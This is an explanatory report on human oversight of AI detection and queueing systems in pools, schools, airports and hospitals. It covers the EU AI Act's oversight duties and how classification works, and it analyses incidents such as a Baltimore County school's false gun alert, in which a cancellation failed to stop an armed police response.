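# Human oversight of AI systems in public facilities: override, review and trained staff

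## AI systems in public facilities and the people who watch over them

Swimming pools, schools, airports and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to spot danger and move people through queues. These systems make mistakes, and operators rely on staff to catch them. This work is called human oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence the system's operation or its effects.

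The operator is the body that runs the facility and uses the AI system, and the supplier is the firm that develops or sells the system. The European Union's AI Act calls them the deployer and the provider. An overseer is a staff member assigned to watch the system and correct it while it runs. An override is any human act that disregards, reverses, replaces or stops what the system has decided or proposed.

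### A pool, a school and a border

At some public pools, software searches footage from cameras above the water for signs of distress, such as long submersion or erratic movement. It then alerts the lifeguards, in some designs through a smartwatch, according to The Conversation's *Drownings are surging in Australia. AI can help*. The system described in Hong Kong's Information Services Department's *康文署擬推AI防遇溺系統* (2026) sounds an alarm and displays a warning. With either system, a lifeguard still has to check the swimmer, decide whether to intervene and carry out any rescue.

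Gun-detection software runs on a school's existing security cameras. It labels the objects in each frame of video, such as a dog, a person or a possible gun, and sends suspect images to a remote centre where people check them (Undark, *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). Omnilert, a Virginia supplier with software in more than 600 schools, has its monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to school security. School officials then decide whether to call the police, though the system can also notify designated officers itself (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026).

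At UK airports, ePassport gates compare a traveller's face with the digital image in the passport and open if the two match and security checks find no problem. Travellers whom a gate rejects see a Border Force officer at a desk. Other officers monitor the gates. At Stansted airport, they work at desks beyond the gates and follow events on computer screens, according to a Jersey Evening Post report on an official inspection.

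The pool cameras and the gun detector alert people that something may need doing, and people then do it. A gate opens or stays shut by itself, which determines who walks on and who joins another queue, so an officer has to interrupt it or deal with the result. Some equipment, such as a weapons scanner at a school entrance, falls in between. The scanner only raises alerts, but staff check each flagged student while others wait, so in practice it also sets the order of the queue.

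### What a false alert costs, and what a miss costs

A false alert is an alert raised when there is no real event. A miss is a real event for which the system raises no alert. The gate can make similar errors by turning away a traveller who should pass or opening for one who should not.

A false drowning alert at a pool draws a lifeguard's attention away from the other swimmers for some seconds. Ordinary behaviour can look like drowning. Hong Kong officials, in am730's *康文署泳池明年首季試驗AI遇溺偵測系統 康體通用AI打擊「炒場」*, mention older people whose heads slip back during water exercises and children who like to hold their breath. If the system misses a real drowning, the swimmer may die unless a lifeguard notices unaided.

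False gun alerts are much more disruptive. At a Florida middle school, the software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown while administrators and police responded (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*).

The number of alerts matters too. According to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*, school leaders in Baltimore told city politicians that entry scanners in 27 high schools handle 14,000 entries each morning and that roughly 30% of entries trigger an alert, nearly all of them for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. That makes about 4,200 alerts a day, or some 155 per school. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and a single BB gun in the next, up to the time of the hearing. If a scanner flags 30% of entries, then even if it never missed a weapon,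 an alert could raise the chance that a given student is armed by a factor of only 1/0.3, or a little over three. Because that chance is tiny to begin with, a flagged student is still very unlikely to be armed.

Scanners can also miss weapons. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife in his backpack through scanners made by Evolv, which also supplies Baltimore, and later attacked a classmate with it, according to police statements cited by Undark. Frequent false alerts can also lead to missed weapons if they cause staff to turn the detector off. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania disabled its detector after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

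When an ePassport gate at the border wrongly rejects a traveller, the error is visible but minor, taking up some of the traveller's time and some of an officer's. The UK government's guidance, *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, tells travellers that most people pass without an issue and that some will go to an officer, for reasons that include further checks on identity or on permission to travel. The more serious error, opening for the wrong person, looks the same as any other opening.

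Little is known about how often each error happens. ZeroEyes, which supplies the Florida system, told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of false alerts and misses. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

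### Approval, supervision and review

People can approve each of an AI system's actions in advance, supervise the system while it runs, or review what it did afterwards.

Human approval suits systems that make recommendations when the decision can wait. Hong Kong's planned "AI city brain" is to forecast flooding and recommend responses. People will check that its recommendations are practical and reasonable, the city's security secretary said in The Standard's *AI recommendations will be human-validated under ‘AI city brain’ system*. Gun detection also uses human approval, but under far more time pressure. Capturing an image, having a person validate it and sending officers reportedly takes under five seconds in total. The clarinet alert reached the school even though the supplier's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection first.

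A reviewer who approves alerts but sees only what the software has flagged can stop a false alert but can't catch an incident the software missed. ZeroEyes presents this restricted view as a privacy feature. Its analysts have no live feed, and their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. A lifeguard is in a better position, at least in principle, because they can still watch the water when there is no alert.

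Officers at the gates use supervision, in which the system acts first and the officer watches and interrupts. Supervision can catch both kinds of error, but only if someone is watching and the error is visible. Review afterwards comes too late to help the swimmer or traveller concerned, but it can reveal patterns, such as one camera that produces most of the false alerts or a group of travellers whom the gates reject more often than others.

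*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) divides the timeline a little differently, into design time, run time and inspection time. This combines approval and supervision and adds a stage before the system goes live. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) treats real-time oversight as the most consequential, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. That reasoning is persuasive for a single drowning or a single traveller, but less so for a fault that only shows up over a thousand cases.

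### From the poolside to the regulator

People who oversee AI systems work at different levels and can fix different problems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe at least three layers of oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In real-time oversight, people halt, change or override single outputs. In systemic oversight, they look at how the system behaves over many cases and retrain it, redesign it or change the work around it. In compliance oversight, they enforce regulations and contracts. One person can hold several of these roles. For example, a lifeguard who dismisses a false alert is doing real-time oversight, and contributes to systemic oversight by then reporting that the same corner of the pool produces a false alert every afternoon.

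A guard at a Baltimore school scanner can wave through a student with a laptop, but changing the scanner's sensitivity or cancelling the contract is up to managers. It took a regulator, the US Federal Trade Commission, to investigate what the supplier, Evolv, claimed about its scanners. A 2024 settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims about them and required it to offer schools a way out of their contracts.

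Higher levels of oversight are a poor substitute for lower ones, however, because inspectors visit only occasionally, while systems such as ePassport gates run every day. In *A re-inspection of ePassport gates*, Neal, the UK's chief inspector of borders, complained in 2023 that first- and second-line assurance, meaning the organisation's own routine checks, should have picked up many of the matters in his six recommendations.

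### The chain

For frontline oversight to correct an error, a person must be present, notice the error, know the right action, and have the authority and time to take it, and the action must take effect. None of these five conditions can make up for the failure of another. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all five would hold about 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). These numbers are invented, and real conditions are not independent, since an exhausted overseer both notices less and judges worse. Still, a set of fairly good arrangements can add up to a mediocre safeguard.

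Sterz and colleagues arrive at a similar list from philosophy and psychology. They take the purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk and ask what a person needs in order to reduce one. Their answer has four parts:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would avert the risk.
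- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course and follow it through. Someone severely short of sleep may lack this, and so may someone whose mind has wandered during a dull watch.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

They define anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control as morally responsible for the outcome, so they sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They also warn against "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a setting in which nobody acts on what the overseer does. Something like the second seems to have happened at Kenwood High School in Maryland in October 2025, when police came for a group of teenagers even though the gun alert had been cancelled.

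The definition is deliberately loose. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applications, the power to disregard its output may be enough. The paper doesn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough in a given place, so an operator cannot derive a staffing level or a training syllabus from it. It does list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, from the design of the controls to time pressure, in a table that links only training to all four conditions. This mapping is a reasoned judgement, and the paper says that parts of it still need empirical research.

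Gaube and colleagues build on this work with a framework that is closer to a checklist. In their framework, monitoring requires that the right information is available, that the overseer can detect it, and that the overseer interprets it correctly. Intervention requires both oversight capability and intervention feasibility. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others. Feasibility means that a useful action exists and is workable in the circumstances.

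| Link in the chain | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A person is present | Assumed | In the definition: oversight needs explicit assignment |
| Notices the error | Epistemic access, self-control | Information availability, detection and interpretation |
| Knows the right action | Epistemic access | Oversight capability (skill) |
| Has the authority and time | Causal power, epistemic access | Oversight capability (authority), intervention feasibility |
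| The action takes effect | Causal power | Intervention feasibility |

Two differences matter for a public facility. The four conditions describe a person who is already at the post. None of them can be met if no one is there, so the chain begins with presence. The chain, however, leaves out the will to act, which both works include. This gap matters because, as Sterz and colleagues point out, overseers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand, even when they are present, informed and fully authorised.

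The 2026 preprint applies its framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not to pools or school gates. In the hiring case, writing down who did what exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave the decision to the other. Gun detection seems open to the same problem, because one reviewer is at the supplier and another is at the school.

Human oversight more often fails because operators wrongly assume it works than because they deliberately weaken it. The European Union briefing lists several flawed assumptions, including that overseers have the authority to decide, have proper means to override the system, know what to do and are able to do it. Where such an assumption is false, Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for harm they have no means to prevent. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026)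 suggests how people feel in this position. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one.

Antioch High School in Nashville was using Omnilert's gun detection software on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old student walked into the cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then shot himself. The gun never came into view of a camera running the software, the company told Undark, so there was no alert. Without one, the system gave the supplier's reviewers and school officials nothing to act on, however alert and well trained the reviewers were and whatever authority the officials had to lock the doors and call the police. Staff on shift that morning could not have fixed the problem, which was where the cameras pointed and which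 of them ran the software. Omnilert has since advised schools to turn on detection for every eligible camera where feasible, a decision managers need to make long before anyone is watching a screen.

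## What laws and official rules require of operators

The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to build systems that people can oversee, and operators to assign people who are able to oversee them. Most of the Act's oversight duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and these duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). The regulation postponed the high-risk duties and softened the duty on staff knowledge.

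The EU AI Act binds operators in the Union, and operators elsewhere if their system's output is used in the Union. It would not normally cover a British airport or a Maryland school, but it would cover a US supplier that sells a gun detector to a school in France. In the amended text, marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "operator" also includes suppliers, importers and distributors. The body that runs a facility has the duties of a "deployer".

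### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 is mainly addressed to suppliers. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a supplier must deliver a high-risk system in such a way that its overseers are able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
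- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without adequate checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The second ability, awareness of automation bias, is a limited safeguard because someone can know about the bias and still accept a wrong output at the end of a long shift. The list also does not require operators to staff the post.

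The supplier can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the operator to carry out, or both. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A separate article obliges operators to follow the supplier's instructions, so the instructions have more legal weight than a manual usually has. If the instructions for a triage tool require a nurse to confirm each ranking, the hospital may choose the nurse and arrange the rota, but it can't drop the confirmation.

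The Act's main provisions on oversight specify a number of people only for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. An operator may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A hospital that used such a system to find a missing patient would need two qualified people available whenever it wanted to act on a match.

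### Article 26: people who can do the overseeing

*Article 26* (European Commission) requires operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't define "necessary", and it leaves operators free to organise their own resources when they carry out the supplier's oversight measures. It makes no exception for lunch breaks or night shifts. On a plain reading, an operator is in breach for as long as it leaves a high-risk system running under an untrained stand-in.

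Operators must also monitor the system in line with the supplier's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident they must inform the supplier immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, whether the system led to them directly or indirectly. A false gun alert that ended with police handcuffing a pupil might qualify even if nobody was hurt, but someone would have to show that it involved a breach of those obligations.

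Operators must keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. This duty covers only logs under the operator's control. A school whose gun alerts go through a supplier's review centre may not control the records made there, so it would need to secure access to them in its contract. An operator that kept logs for only six months could reach a yearly review with half the year's logs already gone.

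Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Public authorities must register their use of such systems, and may not use one that is missing from the EU database. Operators must tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses makes or assists decisions about them.

### Article 4 and the duties that already apply

Article 4 applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, so it already covers a public pool that uses drowning detection. It concerns AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to recognise their opportunities, risks and possible harms. From 2 February 2025, suppliers and operators had to do their best to make sure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they have instead had to take measures to "support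 the development" of AI literacy, without having to guarantee any specific level for any individual.

Operators must still take account of what staff already know, where the system will run and whom it will affect. The duty extends to others who operate the system on their behalf, which seems to include agency lifeguards. But a pool can now comply even if one of its lifeguards learns very little. Article 26 is stricter, because it requires each person assigned to oversight to have the necessary competence. The amended Article 4 also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of compliance, and the Act's board to recommend common objectives.

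The Act's existing bans also apply now. One prohibits inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *Biometrics* page, fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion, so the ban would not stop a pool from using software to detect a drowsy lifeguard. The delay does not cover some transparency duties, including those on suppliers of systems that interact directly with people, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

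The duties in Articles 14 and 26 will arrive in two stages. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. Even then, most of the detail of an oversight plan will be up to the operator:

| Provision | Training content | Staff per shift | Review interval |
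|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 (applies now, all AI systems) | Left to the operator, in light of staff knowledge and setting | Not covered | None |
| Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028, high-risk only) | Lists what overseers must be able to do, with no syllabus or hours | None, except two people to verify a remote biometric match | None |
| Article 26 (same dates, high-risk only) | "Necessary" training, undefined | Left to the operator, within the supplier's instructions | Duty to monitor, with no set interval |

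### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. To be high-risk because of a product, the system must be a regulated product itself or a safety component of one, and that product must require third-party assessment before sale. Annex I of the Act lists the relevant product laws, which cover machinery, lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices, among others. Even then, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly for products in one part of the annex. For the rest, the European Commission can limit Article 14 where the product's own law protects people at least as well.

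The other route is Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and border control. A supplier can exempt a listed use if the system does only a narrow or preparatory task, improves work a person has already completed, or looks for patterns in past decisions. It can't exempt a system that profiles people.

A high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if a person is put in charge of it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change, and a supplier cannot avoid the classification simply by requiring that involvement. The guidelines are a consultation draft from May 2026 that predates the July amendment, and their examples are not exhaustive, but they are still the best available guide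 to how the five cases below would be classified.

**Emergency triage** is the clearest case. Annex III, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes software that prioritises patients in an emergency department without clinically assessing or diagnosing them. Software that schedules medical appointments, or estimates healing times so that a hospital can manage its beds, falls outside this category. Tools that do assess or diagnose are harder to place because they may count as medical devices, in which case the product route and its later date could apply. A hospital using both kinds of triage tool in the same department might then owe oversight duties for one eight months before the other.

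The rules are less clear for **border gates**. Annex III covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people at borders, but excludes the verification of travel documents. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page lists live facial recognition that compares camera feeds with stored templates as high-risk, but not software that checks a passport's chip. An ePassport gate falls between these examples because it compares a traveller's face with the image in their own passport.

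It is unclear whether the high-risk border category covers a gate that only performs one-to-one verification, and none of the Commission's border examples settles the point. The Act defines such verification separately from identification, which supports leaving the gate out, but the category's exclusion mentions only documents, and the gate checks a person. The gate would be high-risk if it also searched for the traveller's face in a watchlist or calculated a risk score to decide who sees an officer, since the Commission treats both uses as high-risk. The two-person rule would not apply to an ordinary gate, whether or not the category covers it, because that rule is tied to remote identification. Software that only estimates crowd size to balance the lanes is outside the border category, provided it does not detect or identify individuals.

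Gun detection in a school is probably not on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page places systems that detect weapons and other objects outside both the law enforcement and biometric categories. Its *Education and vocational training* page places systems that watch school corridors and cafeterias for safety incidents outside the education category, unless they identify people remotely. Software that watches an exam room for cheating, however, is high-risk.

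The remaining possibility is the emergency category, which covers systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid. The Commission's example is a wildfire system that triggers the dispatch of emergency services automatically or gives clear recommendations on where to send staff, which is high-risk even though it supports human decisions. A gun detector that notifies police officers itself looks similar. One that alerts only the school office, where somebody decides whether to call the police, looks more like an ordinary alarm. The Commission does not discuss either detector, but two schools with the same software could have different duties because of a single notification setting. The supplier's stated purpose for the system would also matter, since classification depends on it.

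Danger alone does not put a system in the Act's high-risk class, as drowning detection in swimming pools shows. The detector exists to prevent deaths, which fits the Act's definition of a safety function. The European Commission's draft also lists false negatives, such as a missed drowning, among the failures that can make a component safety-relevant. But the detector must also belong to a listed product that requires third-party assessment, and a swimming pool is not one. The draft treats a camera as a safety component when it detects a person near an industrial robot and stops the machine. A pool camera does a comparable job but has no machine to stop.

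A drowning detector doesn't clearly fit any category in Annex III. The Commission's biometric examples exclude systems that detect people on railway tracks and alert the driver or a security team, because these systems don't identify anyone. A drowning detector that only alerts lifeguards seems closer to these than to a system that dispatches ambulances. Its status could still change if the supplier sold it as part of a regulated product, or if it called the emergency services itself.

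An **ordinary queue system** that counts visitors or balances lanes is also outside the high-risk category. But software that ranks applicants for social housing or home care is high-risk, because their place in the queue affects whether and when they receive an essential public service.

### What other law still demands

An operator whose AI system is not classed as high-risk still has duties under other laws. The AI Act leaves EU law on data protection, consumer protection and product safety in place. If national law requires lifeguards at a pool, buying a detector does not remove that requirement, and the pool's operator remains responsible for the safety of its equipment and swimmers.

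Cameras that film recognisable people also process personal data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the operator needs a lawful basis for filming, must keep the footage secure and may not keep it longer than its purpose requires. If the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the operator must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, which is a written study of the risks to them. The AI Act defines high risk differently, so a pool camera can be high-risk under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

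The two laws can give an operator reasons both to keep records and to delete them. The six-month minimum for logs applies only to high-risk systems, and data protection law can override it even for those. A pool whose system is not high-risk has no such minimum, and the GDPR gives it a reason to delete footage early. If the operator wants to study false alerts at the end of a season, it has to decide beforehand which records it needs and how long it can justify keeping them.

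### Can a rule make a flawed system look safe?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that oversight requirements can legitimise flawed systems, because people cannot do the oversight required of them. If overseers can't reliably spot a system's errors, many of the errors remain. If having overseers also leads an authority to use a system it would otherwise have rejected, the requirement has made things worse, because the public gets a flawed system and the overseer can be blamed for its errors.

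The AI Act is only partly open to this criticism. A supplier can't take a system off the high-risk list by assigning a person to oversee it. But some of the Commission's examples of exempt systems rely on people checking the output. One is a tool that summarises an interview with a benefits applicant, and the summary is then used to decide the claim. The tool is exempt insofar as the case handler attends the interview and can check the summary. Another interprets wildfire or flood data to help decide where to place firefighters in advance, and is exempt because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its output. These tasks are narrower than deciding a claim or dispatching a crew, so there is less room for harm. Still, if the case handler is too busy to read the summary properly, the tool remains exempt even though the reason for exempting it no longer holds.

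One reply to Green is that institutions can test whether oversight works. Whether a person can catch a system's errors depends on the system, the task and the working conditions, so it is better to measure this than to assume the answer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, explores methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive empirical evaluations in high-risk settings.

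A checklist can show that a school has named an overseer, trained them and given them a way to cancel an alert, but it may not show whether cancelling an alert prevents a call to the police. At Kenwood High School, someone cancelled the alert and the police came anyway. A drill that followed a cancelled alert through to the decision to call the police might have exposed the problem.

Testing also takes many trials when the event is rare. Suppose a pool stages 20 emergencies that its detector misses, and the lifeguards notice all 20. If the tests are independent and resemble real emergencies, this result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with lifeguards who miss about one in seven. To rule out a miss rate above one in a hundred, the pool would need about 300 tests without a failure. Few pools could manage that alone, but several operators using the same system could combine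 their results if their staffing and layouts were similar enough.

Green's objection is most convincing where the overseer cannot independently check whether the system is right, as when a gate opens for the wrong person. It is weaker at a pool, where a lifeguard can look at the water. Testing overseers could measure this difference, but it resolves the objection only if the operator is prepared to withdraw a system, or change the work around it, when its overseers fail. Regulators can draw on some of the Act's wording, which requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" and have the "necessary" competence, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires an operator to test its overseers.

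## Override: the powers staff need over alarms and queues

Overriding an AI system can mean disregarding an output, cancelling an alert, reversing an action, replacing a decision or stopping the system. A staff member may have the power to do one of these but not the others. If an oversight plan says only that "staff can override the system", staff may not find out which of these powers they have until an emergency.

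### Five powers

Disregarding an output means taking no action on it. For example, a lifeguard gets a warning about a man floating on his back, looks at him, sees that he is fine and goes back to watching the pool. The warning may still be showing on other staff members' screens.

Cancelling an alert changes its status for everybody. The other recipients learn that they don't need to act, and automatic steps that haven't started won't run. Cancelling adds little to disregarding when the alert goes only to one lifeguard's smartwatch, but if one of a dozen recipients merely disregards an alert, the other eleven may still act on it.

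Reversing an action means undoing something the system has already set off, for example by unlocking doors or recalling a police car. Staff can unlock a door in seconds, but some actions, such as a search at gunpoint, can't be undone.

Substituting a decision means replacing the system's decision with a human one. For example, a border officer might admit a traveller whom the gate turned away, or a triage nurse might move a patient into a more urgent category. Substituting a decision takes more knowledge than disregarding an output, because the person has to choose what happens instead.

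Stopping the system affects everyone who arrives before someone restarts it. A stop can be partial. For example, a school could turn off automatic calls to the police but keep the alerts, and an airport could close one faulty gate.

The EU AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems have most of these powers, but operators decide which staff hold each one. The division below is a proposal, not a legal standard.

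| Power | Who should hold it | How fast it must work | Fallback | Second person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | Every overseer | At once | The overseer keeps watching unaided | No |
| Cancel an alert | The lifeguard at the scene; for gun alerts, a few designated reviewers | Before anyone acts on the alert | Normal service, with the alert still visible as cancelled | Not at a pool; for a gun alert, yes, if one is available immediately |
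| Reverse an action | Whoever controls the door, the gate or the police response | Before the action does harm | The previous state, or the safest one available | Only if reversing could expose people to danger, as when ending a lockdown |
| Substitute a decision | Trained staff who can see the person affected | Before the wait or refusal does harm | The human decision stands until someone reassesses it | To lower a patient's priority, but not to raise it |
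| Stop the system | The shift lead, at any hour; any overseer if the system is causing danger | Seconds, if the system acts by itself | Staffed desks, extra patrols or closure | Not to stop it, but yes to restart it |

How quickly staff must be able to override a system depends on what it does without waiting for a person. In a press release for the third generation of its gun detector, Omnilert gives best-case figures of three seconds for its staff to verify a detection and two more for the system to start a response, which can include locking doors, sounding alarms and dispatching police. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, the school system's reviewers took about two minutes to cancel a false alert, which is quick for people judging an ambiguous picture. If the system had dispatched police automatically, they could have been on their way for most of that time.

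It makes more sense to sort the automatic steps by how easily staff can undo them than to hold the response until someone has checked. A two-minute delay is about seven times as long as the 17-second shooting at Antioch High School. Doors can lock at once, provided somebody can let in a student stranded outside. Armed police are much harder to call off, so a person should validate the alert first, or the dispatcher should at least tell the officers that nobody has confirmed it.

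### Kenwood High School, 20 October 2025

Baltimore County Public Schools, which operates Kenwood, gives a small group of trained staff in its Department of School Safety the power to cancel gun alerts. Under the procedure in its *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), these staff review each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, the department notifies the police. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness.

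On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside the school with three friends, eating Doritos and waiting for a ride home after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. It put the probability at 90%, according to a lawsuit the four students later filed. Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the image and forwarded it, and the alert went out at 7:04 pm. Five people from the school system and ten from the county police received it, according to The Baltimore Banner.

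By 7:06 pm, the school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police officer who works with the schools had looked at the alert and cancelled it. They recognised the object as a bag of crisps, according to the complaint as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, and an automated cancellation notice went to the original recipients.

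At 7:17 pm, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The students allege that she sent him a screenshot of the original image. Because school hours were over, he called the local precinct. According to the complaint, police dispatched officers at 7:21 to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and the first one arrived at 7:23. Officers drew their guns, ordered the four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun.

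The school system's timeline puts the cancellation 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, and the students' complaint also puts it before the police response. The two sides are opponents in court, so their agreement is good evidence that the cancellation came before the search. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* instead places it after the search.

The students' lawyer and school officials disagree about what the principal did. The lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that she had overridden the cancellation, and asked whether she had the authority. School officials said she didn't know that the security office had cleared the incident. She told investigators that she opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to a video and paused it to enlarge the image. She said she noticed the cancellation only after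 she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken with police, who told her that they had cleared the school grounds.

If her account is right, she didn't know the alarm had been cancelled, so she raised a new one using old evidence rather than overriding the cancellation. A rule about who may overrule a cancellation wouldn't have stopped her. She also tried to contact safety staff. If she did so before calling the resource officer, a phone line that somebody always answered might have ended the incident there.

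### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system, and published its findings in November 2025. Investigators found that the crisp bag's reflective surface and the position and angle of Allen's hand had all contributed to the alert. They found no evidence that the software was biased against students of colour, a conclusion that Allen's grandfather rejects.

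Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts sent on to the school system between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification. If both figures describe the same stream of alerts, fewer than 4 in 10,000 initial detections needed the police. Some of the others were not mistakes, since they involved replica weapons or objects worth a closer look. Even so, a 90% score on an alert does not mean a 90% chance that police are needed.

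The most useful finding is that phone users who enlarged the image or watched the video could overlook the text message saying that the alert was cancelled. Users who were most concerned about an image were the most likely to enlarge it, and so were more likely to miss the cancellation.

Investigators also found that school procedures allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to the police as potential active threats. WMAR-2 News reported that the school system loses control over the notifications once police are involved. Officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but provided no attendance logs. The school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training.

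The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- The school system's safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
- School executives and county police should train on the alert procedures twice a year.

The school system said it would adopt the recommendations, and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November.

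The first recommendation has a good statistical basis. If each recipient has a 95% chance of noticing a cancellation, independently of the others, all fifteen will notice it only about 46% of the time (0.95 to the fifteenth power). With three recipients, the figure is about 86%. The 95% is invented, but a cancellation must reach everyone who receives the alert and can call the police, so each extra recipient makes it more likely that someone will miss it.

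However, a shorter list could leave out the principal, who is on site in a real attack and needs to know early. The school could send alerts first to those who can validate them and then to the principal, but the principal's warning would have to wait for validation. Sending everyone a live page would keep the warning fast, and covering the picture with the word "cancelled" if the alert is cancelled would make the correction hard to miss.

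The number of alerts also supports central control over cancellations. Engel says the county gets 12 false positives a day. He is an advocate in the case, but his figure is consistent with the thousands of alerts that staff have received since 2023. If those 12 were spread evenly over the county's 165 schools, each school would get about one every two weeks. A central reviewer on duty all day would handle more alerts that day than a principal sees in five months, and would know the display much better.

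### An override must reach everyone who may act

The cancellation at Kenwood was fast and correct, but it did not stop the alert, which passed from the principal to the resource officer, then to the precinct, and then to the officers in the cars. Each of them could have asked whether the alert was still active. The reviewers had received a picture of a possible gun to assess, but that uncertainty was gone by the time the patrol officers received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

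Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. This is a limited safeguard because the cancellation reaches only the people on the original list, while a screenshot of the alert can be sent to anyone and won't show that the alert was cancelled. Ten county police officers had received the notification, yet the officers who drove to the school apparently didn't know the alert was false. Engel has asked why nobody told them.

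A better safeguard is to check an alert's status just before acting on it. *Omnilert*, published by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing the students, recommends that cancellations go automatically into the police dispatch system and that dispatchers verify an alert's status before sending officers. Dispatchers should also tell officers when a call began with an AI alert. These proposals come from one side of a lawsuit, but the dispatch check is a sound idea because it works even if everyone earlier in the chain has missed the cancellation.

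A dispatcher who hears only about a suspicious person with a weapon has no reason to look for an AI alert. The dispatch system would need to link the report to the alert automatically, for instance by showing any recent alert from the same school whenever someone reports a weapon there.

Officers at the scene are the last people who can catch the error. The students allege that the responding officers had the picture but failed to review it before drawing their guns. In a statement quoted by Parker and Pryce in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*, county police said the officers acted "appropriately and proportionally" on the information they had. Even if that is right, the information was out of date. Correcting it before the officers arrived would have protected the students better than relying on them to reassess a blurry image on the way.

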